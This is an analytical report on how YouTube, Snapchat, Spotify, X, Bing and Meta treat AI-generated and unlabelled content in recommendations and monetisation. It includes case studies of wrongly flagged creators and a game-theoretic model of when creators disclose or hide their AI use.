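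In January 2026 YouTube went further and terminated 16 channels under this policy. According to The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, they had a combined 35 million subscribers, 4.7 billion lifetime views and estimated earnings of $10 million a year. That is an average of nearly 300 million views per channel, so the channels had done very well in YouTube's own recommendations or search before it removed them.

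In July 2026 YouTube replaced the term "inauthentic" with new categories, including "generic or repetitive" and "unsatisfying or off-putting" content. A spokesperson told Tubefilter that the rules had not changed (*YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content*, 2026), but their public wording moved towards quality. Under the older text, a channel was acceptable if the average viewer could clearly tell that its videos differed. In the current text, YouTube also expects each video to offer creative, educational or other value. Creators may use AI to depict a character and story they invented, but not to fill a generic template.

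YouTube applies tests of origin in some places. It denies income to channels whose AI personas pose as human experts on health, law, finance or politics, where a viewer might trust a doctor who does not exist. In December 2026 it began excluding fully AI-generated songs from payouts funded by music subscriptions, although the songs keep their advertising revenue (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). The company's stated aims include reducing the spread of low-quality tracks (quoted in Stereogum, 2026, *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music*). Like Snapchat, YouTube objects to low quality but applies a test of origin. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, expects disputes over how much AI makes a song "fully" AI.

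### Wrong flags and faceless channels

Nathan Little has drawn and animated a cartoon cat called Sydney since 2022. On 12 April 2026, YouTube told him that it had demonetized his channel for inauthentic content. He told Cartoon Brew that the appeal form did not work, that support staff sent him identical template replies, and that nobody would say which videos broke the rule. YouTube let him reapply in July. Little stresses that the company never accused him of using AI. He reuses some animation, and the audio is not always original, but he does not know what triggered the flag. His best guess is that something carried over from TikTok, where the Sydney videos began, and that YouTube's systems treated it differently. A rule against repetition can therefore penalize handmade work even if AI use is not a criterion.

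Marie Hart and Peter Heacock, who make stop-motion films in Philadelphia about a puppet called Tiny Grandma, fared better. After YouTube flagged their channel as inauthentic, they posted a video of themselves to show that they were real, and it went viral. YouTube contacted them within two days and restored their income without requiring the usual video of their working process, according to Cartoon Brew. Their audience also grew much larger.

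YouTube says that a human reviews each appeal against a content decision and that its software acts alone only when it is highly confident. Little's account seems to conflict with that promise, if the promise covers decisions about income. The contrast between the cases also suggests that publicity worked better than the ordinary procedure. But both cases are known because the creators spoke out, so they show that errors happen but not how often.

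A broader complaint comes from human creators who never show their faces, such as narrators of explainers and makers of ambient videos. The Next Web states that YouTube has tuned its recommendations to favour videos with human faces, and that this has reduced these creators' reach. Some have reportedly hired cheap on-camera hosts in response.

The evidence for this is thin. The Next Web offers no traffic data, experiment or statement from YouTube to support its account of the algorithm, and relies largely on creators' reports to *The Hollywood Reporter*. The most prominent of these creators, Doctor NOS, who has 1.7 million subscribers, said that most people who make similar videos without showing their faces "are getting demonetised". But a channel can be demonetised without being recommended less. YouTube's monetisation policy mentions appearing on camera only in its rules on reusing other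 people's material, and there a creator may explain what they added instead.

Faceless channels might be losing viewers for other reasons. AI tools have brought many more competitors into the same formats, so each channel may get a smaller share of the audience. Viewers who have grown wary of synthetic narration may skip such videos, and a recommender that predicts engagement would then show them less often, even if nobody had programmed it to look for faces. The monetisation policy's examples of bad content include slideshows, scrolling text and templated storylines, which are common in faceless videos, so reviewers would probably penalise faceless channels more often even if they never considered the face.

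There are well-documented cases of faceless channels run by people wrongly losing income on YouTube. Such channels have plausibly also lost reach in general, but no one has published a comparison that would show this. A fair test would compare them with similar channels that have a host, before and after YouTube changed its systems, and would track recommendations separately from income.

In any case, a face would be a poor test of human authorship. The Next Web's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* describes a network that offered actors $26 a script to read what appears to be AI-written political commentary on camera. Its videos drew 45 million views. Tani and Massara (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*, report that YouTube terminated 20 channels for spam and deception, but only after the news site Semafor had exposed the network.

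### Snapchat's exception for its own tools

Snap's eligibility rule has an exception for videos that creators make with Snapchat's own AI tools. The announcement describes the exception as covering content "enhanced or edited" with them. The guidelines are broader, and make AI-generated content eligible if the creator made it within Snapchat. On that wording, if two people used the same prompt, one in Snapchat's generator and one in a rival's, and got almost the same clip, only the Snapchat clip could appear in Spotlight.

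Snap's best defence is that it can recognise its own tools' output, which always carries transparency indicators, whereas it must rely on an imperfect detector for much of what comes from elsewhere. But this can't explain why Snap also excludes outside videos that their makers have disclosed as AI-generated, since it knows the origin of those just as well. If reliable marking were the concern, Snap could accept any generator whose output carried a signature or watermark that it could read.

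Another possible defence is that it is harder to mass-produce videos with tools inside a phone app than with a service that software can call thousands of times an hour. Snap does not make this argument, and limiting how much of an account's AI video can be recommended would address bulk posting more directly.

The exception therefore gives Snap's tools an advantage that neither quality nor honesty explains. It hurts rivals that sell complete video generation, though how much is unclear. Rival editing tools are unaffected, because a human-made video with some AI editing is not "wholly" AI-generated whichever program did the editing. A creator who posts the same clip on several platforms may not care enough about Spotlight to switch generators, but for one who depends on Spotlight income, Snap's generator is now the only one that offers access to the audience. If a much larger platform adopted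 the same exception, it could steer the whole market for video generators.

By contrast, when LinkedIn introduced the slop button, it replaced "enhance your post", its AI tool for rewriting members' posts, with a proofreader. YouTube's owner, Google, sells its own video generators, but The Next Web reports that YouTube does not penalise any AI-labelled video in recommendations, so using Google's tools does not make a video more eligible for recommendation.

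### Whether a quality test is enough

A platform that could measure quality well would seem to have little need for provenance. It could demote bad work by people and machines alike, and recommend an animator's AI-assisted film on its merits. It also wouldn't have to decide how much AI makes a song "fully" AI. Little's case shows that quality tests can be wrong, but an origin test would only replace those errors with different ones.

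The main reply is that generated material can pass quality tests cheaply and in bulk. Suppose a filter accepts half of all human videos and only 1% of generated ones. A person who makes four videos a month gets two through, while an operator who generates 10,000 gets 100 through and can study them to improve the next batch. The filter would have to reject 99.98% of generated videos to limit the operator to two.

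DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) found more than two dozen channels that published AI-generated political videos in the style of news reports, with synthetic hosts and automated narration. Some showed events that never happened. The channels collected nearly two billion views and close to two million subscribers at low cost. The network of paid actors also reached real people, and its commenters overlapped with the audiences of other right-leaning channels.

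These successes show that generated material can win attention, which is what most recommenders predict, but not that it would pass a test of accuracy or originality. The DFRLab channels should have failed one. A defender of quality tests can say that YouTube had been measuring the wrong thing. But accuracy is much harder to check than clicks, and generators keep making it easier to produce material that needs checking.

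Signs of mass production are an easier way to find bulk operations, and they don't depend on how polished each item is. Investigators who compared the transcripts of the paid-actor network found that two of its channels shared 304 script segments. Provenance checks on the video would have missed this, since a camera could have signed genuine footage of a real actor. Judging each channel separately could miss it too, because an operator can spread the output across accounts. Semafor traced the network to an entrepreneur who denies a link to one of its channels. He had written that he was running 106 YouTube accounts and wanted 300. Comparing videos across accounts would make it harder to spread output this way, whether a person or a model wrote the scripts.

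Provenance is more useful against realistic footage of events that never took place. A fake clip of a flood can pass tests of polish, engagement and repetition. YouTube's policy on "unsatisfying" content already denies income for realistic visuals that trick viewers into believing in a fake disaster. To enforce that rule, the company has to know that the footage is synthetic or find out some other way that the disaster never happened. It already has some of this evidence from the signed metadata, Google SynthID watermarks and in-house detectors it uses to label AI video.

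## Ranking by who is behind the account

While YouTube, LinkedIn and Snapchat mostly judge individual uploads, other services judge the account, so one decision affects the reach of everything posted from it. Spotify withholds recommendations from artists whose public identity is an AI-generated person, and X has given paying subscribers more reach. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, says that Microsoft's search engine Bing takes into account a certificate that news publishers earn by passing an audit.

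### Spotify's two badges

In the summer of 2025, a supposed band called the Velvet Sundown collected millions of streams on Spotify within weeks. Its creators distributed AI-generated photos of the imaginary musicians (Fortune, 2026), and its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist (Michigan Public). Spotify's recommender therefore helped the deception spread.

Spotify has since introduced two badges. One, "Verified by Spotify", launched on 30 April 2026 and is a green tick for artists who show signs of a real career. Spotify normally looks for at least 10,000 monthly listeners over three consecutive months, 1,000 followers, and public markers such as linked social accounts, concert dates or merchandise. Repeated spam or impersonation counts against an artist. Profiles that mainly represent AI-generated artists do not qualify, but musicians who use AI tools do if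 they present themselves honestly. *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026) reports that Spotify had verified 300,000 artists by October. Spotify presents this badge as information for listeners and does not promise verified artists more recommendations.

Spotify's "AI Persona" badge directly affects recommendations. Spotify announced it in August 2026 and began showing it in mid-September. It marks an artist whose public identity is an AI-generated photorealistic human. Artists can declare this themselves, and Spotify's reviewers can apply a "Likely AI Persona" badge to those who don't. By default, neither Spotify's editors nor its algorithms recommend music from a profile with either badge, except to listeners who have deliberately engaged with the artist, for example by following them (PPC Land, 2026).

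Spotify's AI persona badge concerns the name and pictures on a profile, not the music. Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* tells listeners that a badged artist's music may be fully human-made. Hypebot's *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026) explains that the badge does not apply to artists who use AI but appear as a real person, under a stage name or as a non-photorealistic character. Deezer's rule depends on the audio, so it often gives the opposite result.

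| Profile and music | Spotify's AI Persona rule | Deezer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real singer, own performances, some AI help | Eligible | Eligible |
| Real person, fully AI-generated songs | Eligible | Excluded |
| Photorealistic virtual band, human-made songs | Excluded | Eligible |
| Cartoon band, fully AI-generated songs | Eligible | Excluded |
| Photorealistic virtual singer, fully AI-generated songs | Excluded | Excluded |

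Spotify may still keep an eligible song out of recommendations for other reasons. By October it had filtered more than 50 million tracks that it considered slop or spam. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) quotes the company's list of signals for that filter, which includes listener engagement, upload patterns, metadata and several outside AI detectors. Spotify therefore still considers how the music was made, along with other signals.

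### Why Spotify judges the portrait

Spotify argues that artists use AI in many different ways, but that it can clearly determine whether a profile represents a real person. It also says that listeners dislike discovering that an artist who seemed human is AI-generated. PPC Land adds that checking profiles has a practical advantage, because an audio detector needs updating as new music generators appear, while a portrait on a profile page stays the same.

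PPC Land, though, overstates how easy generated faces are to identify. Image generators are also improving, and a reviewer has to tell a generated portrait from a heavily retouched photograph. Spotify has not disclosed an error rate, the standard it applies to appeals, or how quickly a successful appeal would restore an artist's recommendations.

The rule suits the aim of preventing deception, because listeners know a cartoon rabbit isn't real, and a real singer who generates a backing track is still a real singer. But it poorly serves Spotify's second aim of "elevating music from authentic artists building careers in music". The operator of a fake singer can replace the portrait with a drawing, keep the same generated songs and fall outside the definition. Spotify may review the profile again after such a change, but under its definition it would have no reason to keep the badge. Human songwriters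 who invent a photorealistic frontwoman, however, lose recommendations for music they wrote and played themselves.

Artists gain little by disclosing an AI Persona. Those who declare one lose default recommendations immediately, while those who stay silent keep them unless Spotify notices. If caught, they face the same exclusion, with the word "Likely" added to the badge. Small acts that stay silent run even less risk, because Spotify begins its reviews with artists above an undisclosed audience threshold. If Spotify made disclosed personas eligible for default recommendations with the badge showing, as Instagram does for labelled realistic posts, listeners would still be protected from deception and artists would have a reason to be honest.

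The threshold makes sense for catching another act like the Velvet Sundown, since labels on popular profiles reach the most listeners. But it leaves out most synthetic music. By October, Spotify had given badges to thousands of profiles, while it had filtered tens of millions of tracks as slop or spam.

### Verification and newcomers

Spotify says that more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for were verified at launch. That figure leaves out new artists whom nobody searches for yet. The company also prioritizes artists with active fan interest over makers of "functional" music for background listening, so a human composer of sleep music who never tours may wait a long time for the verification badge.

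The listener threshold does little harm while the badge carries no ranking benefit. If the badge improved ranking, the threshold would favor artists who already have an audience. Suppose Spotify gave verified artists 20% more recommended listeners. An artist with 11,000 monthly listeners, half of them from recommendations, would rise to 12,100. A similar artist with 9,000 would stay at 9,000, or lose some listeners if the extra recommendations came at the expense of unverified artists.

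Spotify can make exceptions, but its commitment to them seems to have weakened. In an earlier version of its criteria, Spotify said it wanted to make sure it reviewed artists with cultural importance or growing momentum who missed the numerical thresholds. It now says only that it "may also consider" them.

Wieduwilt (2026), in *Spotify Verified by Spotify badge in 2026 excludes AI artists*, argues that reviewers apply the AI exclusion inconsistently. He notes that Spotify verified the virtual artist angelbaby, whose profile shows an animated rabbit, but not ai.mogen, a voice clone that the musician Imogen Heap authorised. This comparison is weak because angelbaby had nearly 490,000 monthly listeners, while ai.mogen had 8,529, which is below the normal threshold. His stronger example is Olivia B. Moore, an AI artist who has no badge despite having about 500,000 listeners and active social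 accounts. Spotify could still be applying the exclusion consistently if it judged that Moore's profile primarily represented an AI artist and angelbaby's did not, but it has not defined "primarily".

People can also fake evidence of a career. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* describes Slime Dot, an R&B act with over 100,000 monthly listeners whom critics accused of being AI-generated. Slime Dot had posted a picture with Drake and denied the accusation in an interview with GQ. If the critics are right, a fabricated artist can get press coverage and a social media presence as well as listeners. Concerts are harder to fake, but requiring them would exclude many musicians who only record.

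### Paid reach on X

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, its blue checkmark meant that staff had confirmed the identity of a notable person or organisation. The next month, Twitter began selling the checkmark with an $8 monthly subscription. Buyers quickly impersonated companies and celebrities. One account posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free, and Twitter suspended sales until December.

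Twitter's 2023 ranking code also gave paying subscribers more reach by doubling or quadrupling their posts' scores. Among followers, a subscriber's post with a score of 0.10 would rise to 0.40 and rank above a non-subscriber's post at 0.30, even though the model had predicted three times as much engagement for the non-subscriber's post. Engineers could change these default multipliers, so the code does not show which values applied on any given day.

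X's newer code, published in January 2026, has no multiplier for subscribers in its scoring steps, and the company says it removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules. However, X kept the weights private and still sells subscriptions that promise higher placement for replies. The scheduling company Buffer compared more than 18 million posts from 2024 and 2025 and found that Premium accounts got about ten times the reach of ordinary ones. That figure does not isolate the effect of paying, because subscribers probably also post more seriously and have more followers. A better test would follow the same accounts before and after they subscribed, alongside similar accounts that never did.

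In *Account Verification on Social Media*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled 15 million English-language tweets and compared the accounts' verification status just before Twitter's switch to paid verification with their status about two months later. Accounts that posted conservative political content, spoke well of Musk or promoted cryptocurrencies were more likely than others to have gained a checkmark. These were early buyers, and later subscribers may differ. More than half of the 299 Americans they surveyed misunderstood what the blue checkmark required.

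NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined the 250 posts with the most engagement that promoted any of ten false or unsubstantiated claims during the first week of the Israel–Hamas war in October 2023. Verified accounts had posted 74% of them. The badge therefore did not keep falsehoods from spreading widely, but this doesn't show that subscribers were less truthful than others, because NewsGuard did not report what share of the most popular accurate posts also came from verified accounts. If that share was also 74%, the ranking boost had raised everything subscribers posted.

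In *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content*, Corsi (2024) analysed about 2.7 million posts on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023, grouping them by engagement and follower count. Posts with links to low-credibility sites received more impressions overall than comparable posts, and low-credibility posts from verified accounts were among those amplified more strongly. But at that time both paying subscribers and people verified under the old system had the checkmark, so the result cannot be attributed to payment.

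On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of its three findings was that the checkmark deceived users, because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Commission noted that the law does not require platforms to verify users, but forbids them to claim falsely that they have. The checkmark finding concerned what X told users and did not forbid X to sell reach. An openly labelled "subscriber" badge with the same ranking multiplier would raise a different legal question.

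### Certified publishers on Bing

News organisations can earn a certificate through the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), which Reporters Without Borders started and which published its standard in 2019. A publisher answers detailed questions about matters such as ownership, funding, editorial independence and corrections, publishes the answers, and can then have an independent auditor check them. The answers are machine-readable, so a search engine can use them without assessing each newsroom itself.

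The JTI certificate describes how a publisher works, so an audited newspaper can still print an error. Local sites can also be scrupulous without being certified. JTI is therefore better for giving sources a modest ranking boost than for judging individual articles, and it does not show whether a photograph in an article was taken with a camera or generated by AI.

Reporters Without Borders says that Bing uses JTI as a signal when it surfaces news sources. Microsoft's guidance for website owners lists a site's reputation among the things Bing considers, but Microsoft does not appear to have disclosed how much weight certification carries, or whether it affects ordinary results as well as news. Neither organisation appears to have published measurements of certification's effect on ranking or traffic. Certified publishers may well receive more visitors from Bing, but that would not show that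 certification is the cause, because large, established outlets are more likely both to seek certification and to rank highly without it.

Anyone with access to traffic data could measure the effect without Microsoft's help. Publishers obtain certification at different times, so a researcher could compare the change in each one's Bing traffic after certification with the change over the same period for publishers still waiting for their audit. Traffic from another search engine would help account for busy news periods. If certified publishers gained traffic from Bing but not from elsewhere, the signal would probably be responsible. Without such a test, JTI is evidence that a search engine can adopt an audited source signal, but it provides little evidence about whether doing so changes what people read.

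### What a badge has to cost

The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a costly signal distinguishes two kinds of people only if it is worth acquiring for one kind and not for the other. Suppose a badge is worth *V*h to an honest creator and costs them *c*h, while it is worth *V*d to a deceptive creator and costs them *c*d. The badge separates the two when *c*h < *V*h and *c*d > *V*d.

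A flat subscription costs honest and deceptive accounts the same, so it separates them only if the badge is worth more than its price to the honest creator and less than its price to the deceiver. Often the badge is worth more to the deceiver. If extra reach is worth $3 a month to a hobby photographer and $50 to a scammer, an $8 badge will attract only the scammer.

Charging for verification deters some abuse. Musk defended it in 2023 as the only realistic answer to swarms of AI bots, and at $8 a month per account, an operator who needs 10,000 accounts would pay $80,000 a month. The fee works against bots that each earn very little, but an operator with a few profitable accounts can treat it as a business expense, and a ranking boost makes that expense more worthwhile.

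A publisher with real editors and open accounts can answer an auditor's questions more easily than one that would have to invent them. But the publisher pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. It matters that a publisher can pay and still fail, because a badge that requires only payment mainly identifies people who want reach.

Criteria that are hard for deceivers to meet can also be hard for beginners. Spotify's requirement of 10,000 listeners is hard for an honest newcomer, while a fraudster could try to meet it with the bots that inflate streams. A fairer ranking signal would let new artists qualify through evidence that doesn't depend on popularity, such as a live video check or project files, with human review for unusual cases. A platform could also reserve some recommendations for unverified newcomers, so they could build a record before applying.

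### Anonymous and pseudonymous makers

Platforms can check identity without making anyone's legal name public. Wieduwilt reports that Spotify verified Daft Punk, Marshmello and Gorillaz, who perform behind masks or cartoon characters. The company asks for "a clear, accountable identity", and a stage name with years of releases and concerts can provide one. This favours established pseudonyms over new ones, since a masked producer with no concerts has much less evidence to offer.

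The AI Persona rule creates a risk for musicians who want privacy. Suppose a singer writes and performs every song but hides her face behind a generated portrait of a woman who does not exist. Spotify tells artists to consider the badge if the identity they present "isn't based on a real person", and hers arguably is based on one. But its guidance for listeners depends on whether the generated image could make them believe the person in it is real, and hers could. PPC Land notes that Spotify has not explained how it treats real performers with synthetic imagery. She could avoid the problem by using a drawing or a photograph of her hands, but only if she knows about the rule before a reviewer finds her profile.

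The danger is greater for someone who posts evidence of police violence or corruption. A document check creates a record linking the account to a person, and the platform may leak it or have to hand it to the authorities. A paid subscription usually creates such a record too. JTI can protect an individual reporter because the publisher takes responsibility, but an outlet working in exile may be unable to name its owners or staff safely.

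Ranking verified accounts higher pushes other accounts lower, so it puts pressure on pseudonymous users to identify themselves even if the platform never demotes them directly. The platform could limit the harm by keeping the boost small and letting pseudonymous accounts earn the same boost through their conduct over time.

A trustworthy capture record can help establish when an unknown bystander filmed eyewitness footage and with what device, which an identity badge cannot do. Identity checks are better suited to holding publishers accountable across many items. If an account repeatedly publishes fabrications, the platform can withdraw its badge and make it harder for the same person to start again under another name.

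## Meta's limits on undisclosed AI content

In 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, chose to keep recommending realistic AI images, video and audio if their makers label them, and to withhold recommendations when it detects such material without a label. Spotify, by contrast, stops recommending AI personas by default even when they disclose that they are AI.

### From an optional label to a condition of reach

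Meta already required some labels at the start of the year. In April, its help page listed a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market, a song with AI-generated vocals and a reel with a realistic AI voiceover as content that needed a label. Still images needed no label, however convincing. Meta warned on the page that there "may be penalties" for leaving off a required label.

In May Instagram introduced "AI creator", an optional account-wide label for people who regularly use AI tools. Social Media Today reports that it appeared on both the profile and the account's posts. Instagram said at the time that the label would not affect how its algorithm distributed content, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, so creators had no reach to gain by adding it. The label was also vague. An illustrator who used an image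 generator and the operator of an invented fashion model could both use it, although only the model's followers might be wrong about whom they were following.

On 31 August Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and narrowed it to accounts featuring a person who "was generated or substantially created with AI", in the definition quoted by Net Influencer. Such accounts become ineligible for recommendation in places such as Reels and Explore if they are unlabelled. Instagram's reason resembles Spotify's. Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* quotes a spokesperson who said that users "don't like coming across a profile that seems human" and later finding out that it isn't. Meta phased in detection of unlabelled accounts over the following weeks.

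On 2 December Meta extended the condition to individual posts on Instagram and Facebook, and added photorealistic still images to the content that needs a label. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately. Facebook also replaced its "AI creator" tag with "AI-generated Page". *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person lose reach if they do not use the tag.

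### What needs a label

Meta requires labels only on AI material that viewers could mistake for the real thing, and it exempts posts with only minimal AI edits. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, mentions the animated soap operas about quarrelling fruit that were popular at the time, which need no label because nobody would take them for footage. The rule does little about low-quality AI material as such, since a dull generated video stays eligible if it is a cartoon or carries a label.

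Whether an account needs the profile label depends on whether the person it presents is real. According to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026), people who only use AI tools in their work don't need it. For example, a travel writer who appears in her own videos and posts a generated sunset that looks like a photograph has to label the sunset but not her profile. If the travel writer is invented, the account's operator has to label the profile, and Instagram then shows that label beside any post that has no AI label of its own.

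In April, Meta's list of content that needs an AI label included realistic AI voiceovers, regardless of what the video showed. If Meta still interprets the rule that way, someone who films real events but uses a synthetic voice because of a speech impairment must either use the same label as someone who fabricated the whole scene or break the rule.

### What happens without one

When Meta detects an unlabelled post that needs a label, it notifies the creator and can exclude the post from Explore, Reels suggestions and recommendations in the main feed. In both cases Meta is applying an eligibility rule, like Deezer's and Snapchat's, although Engadget called the August measure a demotion in its headline.

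The creator can recover eligibility by adding the label, or by asking Meta to review the decision if they think it is wrong. For profiles, Instagram shows the restriction and offers the appeal in its Account Status dashboard. Meta also restricts entire profiles or Pages whose owners repeatedly fail to label posts. Press coverage does not give the number of violations that triggers this or the length of the restriction.

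Sunnetci reports that Instagram and its editing app, Edits, have begun to warn people before they publish a file that contains signs of AI use. Someone who forgot the label can then add it without losing reach.

Meta restricts only the posts it detects. Harrison Dupré doubts that enforcement will be effective, and points to realistic AI videos of child abuse that Meta had failed to remove, a more serious failure than missing a label. Meta employees also told *The Guardian* that the company's move towards automated moderation had been a "mess", though Meta disputed this.

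### The choice between disclosing and concealing

Creators who know that detection is imperfect can weigh the cost of a label against the chance of getting away without one. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a mathematical model of this decision. They do not fit it to data from real creators, so it can show which quantities matter but not how large they are on Instagram. The model uses these symbols:

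- *v* is the quality of the AI-made item, measured by the engagement it would attract if viewers did not know its origin. A human-made item has a quality of 1.
- *f* is the share of that value that remains when viewers see an AI label. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a low *f* means that viewers strongly dislike AI in that kind of content.
- *k* is the share of the remaining value that survives if the platform exposes AI use that the creator hid. It also lies between 0 and 1.
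- *β* is the probability that the platform's software classifies an item correctly. It lies between one half and 1.
- *p* is the penalty for a concealed item that the platform detects.
- *r* is the platform's share of revenue, *c* is the cost of making an item by hand, and *δ* is the fraction of that cost that remains with AI.

A creator who discloses receives *fv*, while one who conceals receives *fkv* − *p* if caught, which happens with probability *β*, and the full *v* otherwise. Concealing therefore yields *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v* on average. The platform takes its share *r* and the creator pays the production cost *δc* either way, so neither affects the choice.

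Suppose an AI item would do as well as a human one if nobody knew it was AI (*v* = 1), a label halves its value (*f* = 0.5), and exposure cuts the remaining value by a fifth (*k* = 0.8). Disclosure is then worth 0.5. If the software is right 60% of the time and there is no penalty, concealment is worth more, at 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64. The platform has to set the penalty *p* above about 0.23 to make disclosure the better choice. If the software is right 90% of the time, concealment is worth 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46, so disclosure is better even without a penalty. With no penalty, the two are equal when accuracy is about 83%.

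More generally, creators do better by disclosing when the penalty *p* is greater than *v*[(1 − *β*) − *f*(1 − *βk*)] / *β*. The lower a creator's *f*, the larger the penalty needed. With no penalty and 60% accuracy, everyone whose *f* is below about 0.77 prefers to conceal. At 90% accuracy, that threshold falls to about 0.36.

The people most tempted to hide AI use are those whose audiences would mind it most. An artist who generates alien landscapes loses little by labelling them, but a label could destroy most of the value of a fake doctor's advice. Engadget cites a *New York Times* investigation that found hundreds of AI-generated "wellness" influencers, some of whom claimed to be doctors. Viewers most need labels on accounts like those.

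### Why excluding disclosed work rewards hiding

A platform could remove the choice by refusing to recommend any AI item, as Snapchat does for most wholly AI-generated videos. The table compares four rules using the same values, *v* = 1, *f* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.8. For simplicity, an item the platform won't recommend counts as worthless, although followers may still see it.

| Rule | Disclose | Conceal, 60% accuracy | Conceal, 90% accuracy |
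|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Disclosed items eligible, detected items excluded for good | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Disclosed and detected items both excluded | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Disclosed items eligible, detected items restored in full once labelled | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The second and third rules punish a concealed item equally and differ only in how they treat an honest creator's item, which is worth 0.5 under the second rule and nothing under the third. Under the third rule, creators gain by concealing at any detection accuracy below 100%, because an item that escapes detection still has some value. At 60% accuracy, the platform would have to add a further penalty of about 0.67 times the value of an undetected item to remove that gain, for example by restricting the creator's later posts.

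Defenders of exclusion can reply that it discourages people from using AI at all, which may be the platform's real aim. In the model, this holds when AI saves little. With the values that Wu and colleagues use in their figures, *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5, a human-made item earns its creator 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A concealed AI item under the third rule earns 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, minus the cost of making it. Working by hand therefore earns more unless AI cuts the cost to less than 16% of that of human work. Generators often cut it much further, and the creators who remain under the third rule are then those who hide their use of AI.

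Even under the second rule, some creators would still conceal their use of AI. Disclosure is worth *fv* and concealment is worth (1 − *β*)*v*, so disclosure is the better choice only if *f*, the share of value that survives a label, exceeds 1 − *β*, the share of AI items that the platform misses. If the platform catches 60% of AI items, a fake doctor with an *f* of 0.1 would still conceal, because concealment is worth 0.4*v* and disclosure is worth 0.1*v*. In that case, better detection would help more than a better label.

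### Meta's second chance

Meta's treatment of a first offence is closer to the fourth row of the table, though its rule looks like the second. If Meta catches an unlabelled post, the creator can add the label and become eligible again. The factor *k* probably no longer applies, because the post then seems to carry the same kind of label as one disclosed from the start. Concealment is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 at 60% accuracy, compared with 0.5 for disclosure. Even at 90% accuracy, the creator does slightly better by waiting for the notice.

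The creator still loses some value while the post is ineligible. If that loss is a share *ℓ* of the post's labelled value, concealment is worth 0.7 − 0.3*ℓ* at 60% accuracy, so disclosure is the better choice only if *ℓ* exceeds two-thirds. At 90% accuracy, a loss of about 11% is enough. But a post that Meta catches late may already have reached most of its audience without a label, leaving little value to lose.

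This makes the penalty for repeat offenders much more important. Suppose Meta restricted a profile after its third detected post. At 60% accuracy, a creator who always conceals would reach that point after five posts on average. In the worst case for Meta, where a post loses nothing before its eligibility returns, each of those posts earns 0.2 more than it would have with a label. The total gain is 1.0, as much as two labelled posts earn, so a restriction that takes away more than two labelled posts' worth of reach would cancel it. A creator with an established following would lose far more than that, but someone who runs dozens of disposable accounts could open another, and a careful offender could conceal until the second notice and then comply.

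The warning before publication has a similar weakness. It helps people who made a mistake, but it could also show evaders which files Meta recognises. They can take a screenshot or strip the metadata and try again until no warning appears. Wu and colleagues' model leaves out this learning because it holds detection accuracy fixed. If evasion reduced accuracy from 90% to 60%, a creator with an *f* of 0.3 would switch from disclosure to concealment even if Meta permanently excluded detected posts.

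Meta could keep the warning and a way to recover from honest mistakes while making deliberate evasion less attractive. It might restore a first post immediately but impose a growing delay on each later one. It might also count a post more heavily if someone has removed its metadata and another signal identifies it as AI-generated. Both measures need a low error rate, since a delay also hurts anyone wrongly flagged.

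### Who gains from mandatory disclosure

Wu and colleagues also compare a platform that requires disclosure with one that only labels the AI items its software detects, without punishing anyone. Requiring disclosure raises the platform's profit only when AI work is of moderate quality and brings moderate savings.

Creators keep the savings from using AI, while the platform earns a share of engagement. Some creators will therefore switch to AI even though a labelled item attracts fewer viewers than a human one would have. A disclosure rule discourages them from switching. But once AI items attract many more viewers than human work, the platform is better off letting more of them go unlabelled.

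In the model, with *r* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5, *β* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8, the rule is worthwhile for the platform at an AI quality of 1.2 only if AI saves between about 28% and 91% of the cost of human work. If AI saves 20%, the rule is worthwhile only for qualities between about 0.86 and 1.14. Below 0.86, nobody uses AI and the rule makes no difference.

Creators as a group lose in every case the paper considers. If AI work is as good as human work (*v* = 1) and costs 20% less to make, then by the paper's formulas the rule cuts the share of creators who use AI from 24% to 14%. The platform's profit rises by about 0.7%, and creators' total profit falls by about 2.2%. In absolute terms, creators lose more than twice what the platform gains.

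The rule can also suppress good AI work. Wu and colleagues show that the rule raises average quality on the platform when AI work is worse than human work, and in most cases lowers it when AI work is better. If AI quality is 1.1 and the other values stay the same, the share of creators using AI falls from 37% to 22%, and average quality falls from about 1.04 to 1.02. The platform would still profit from the rule, so it has no financial reason to avoid this drop in quality.

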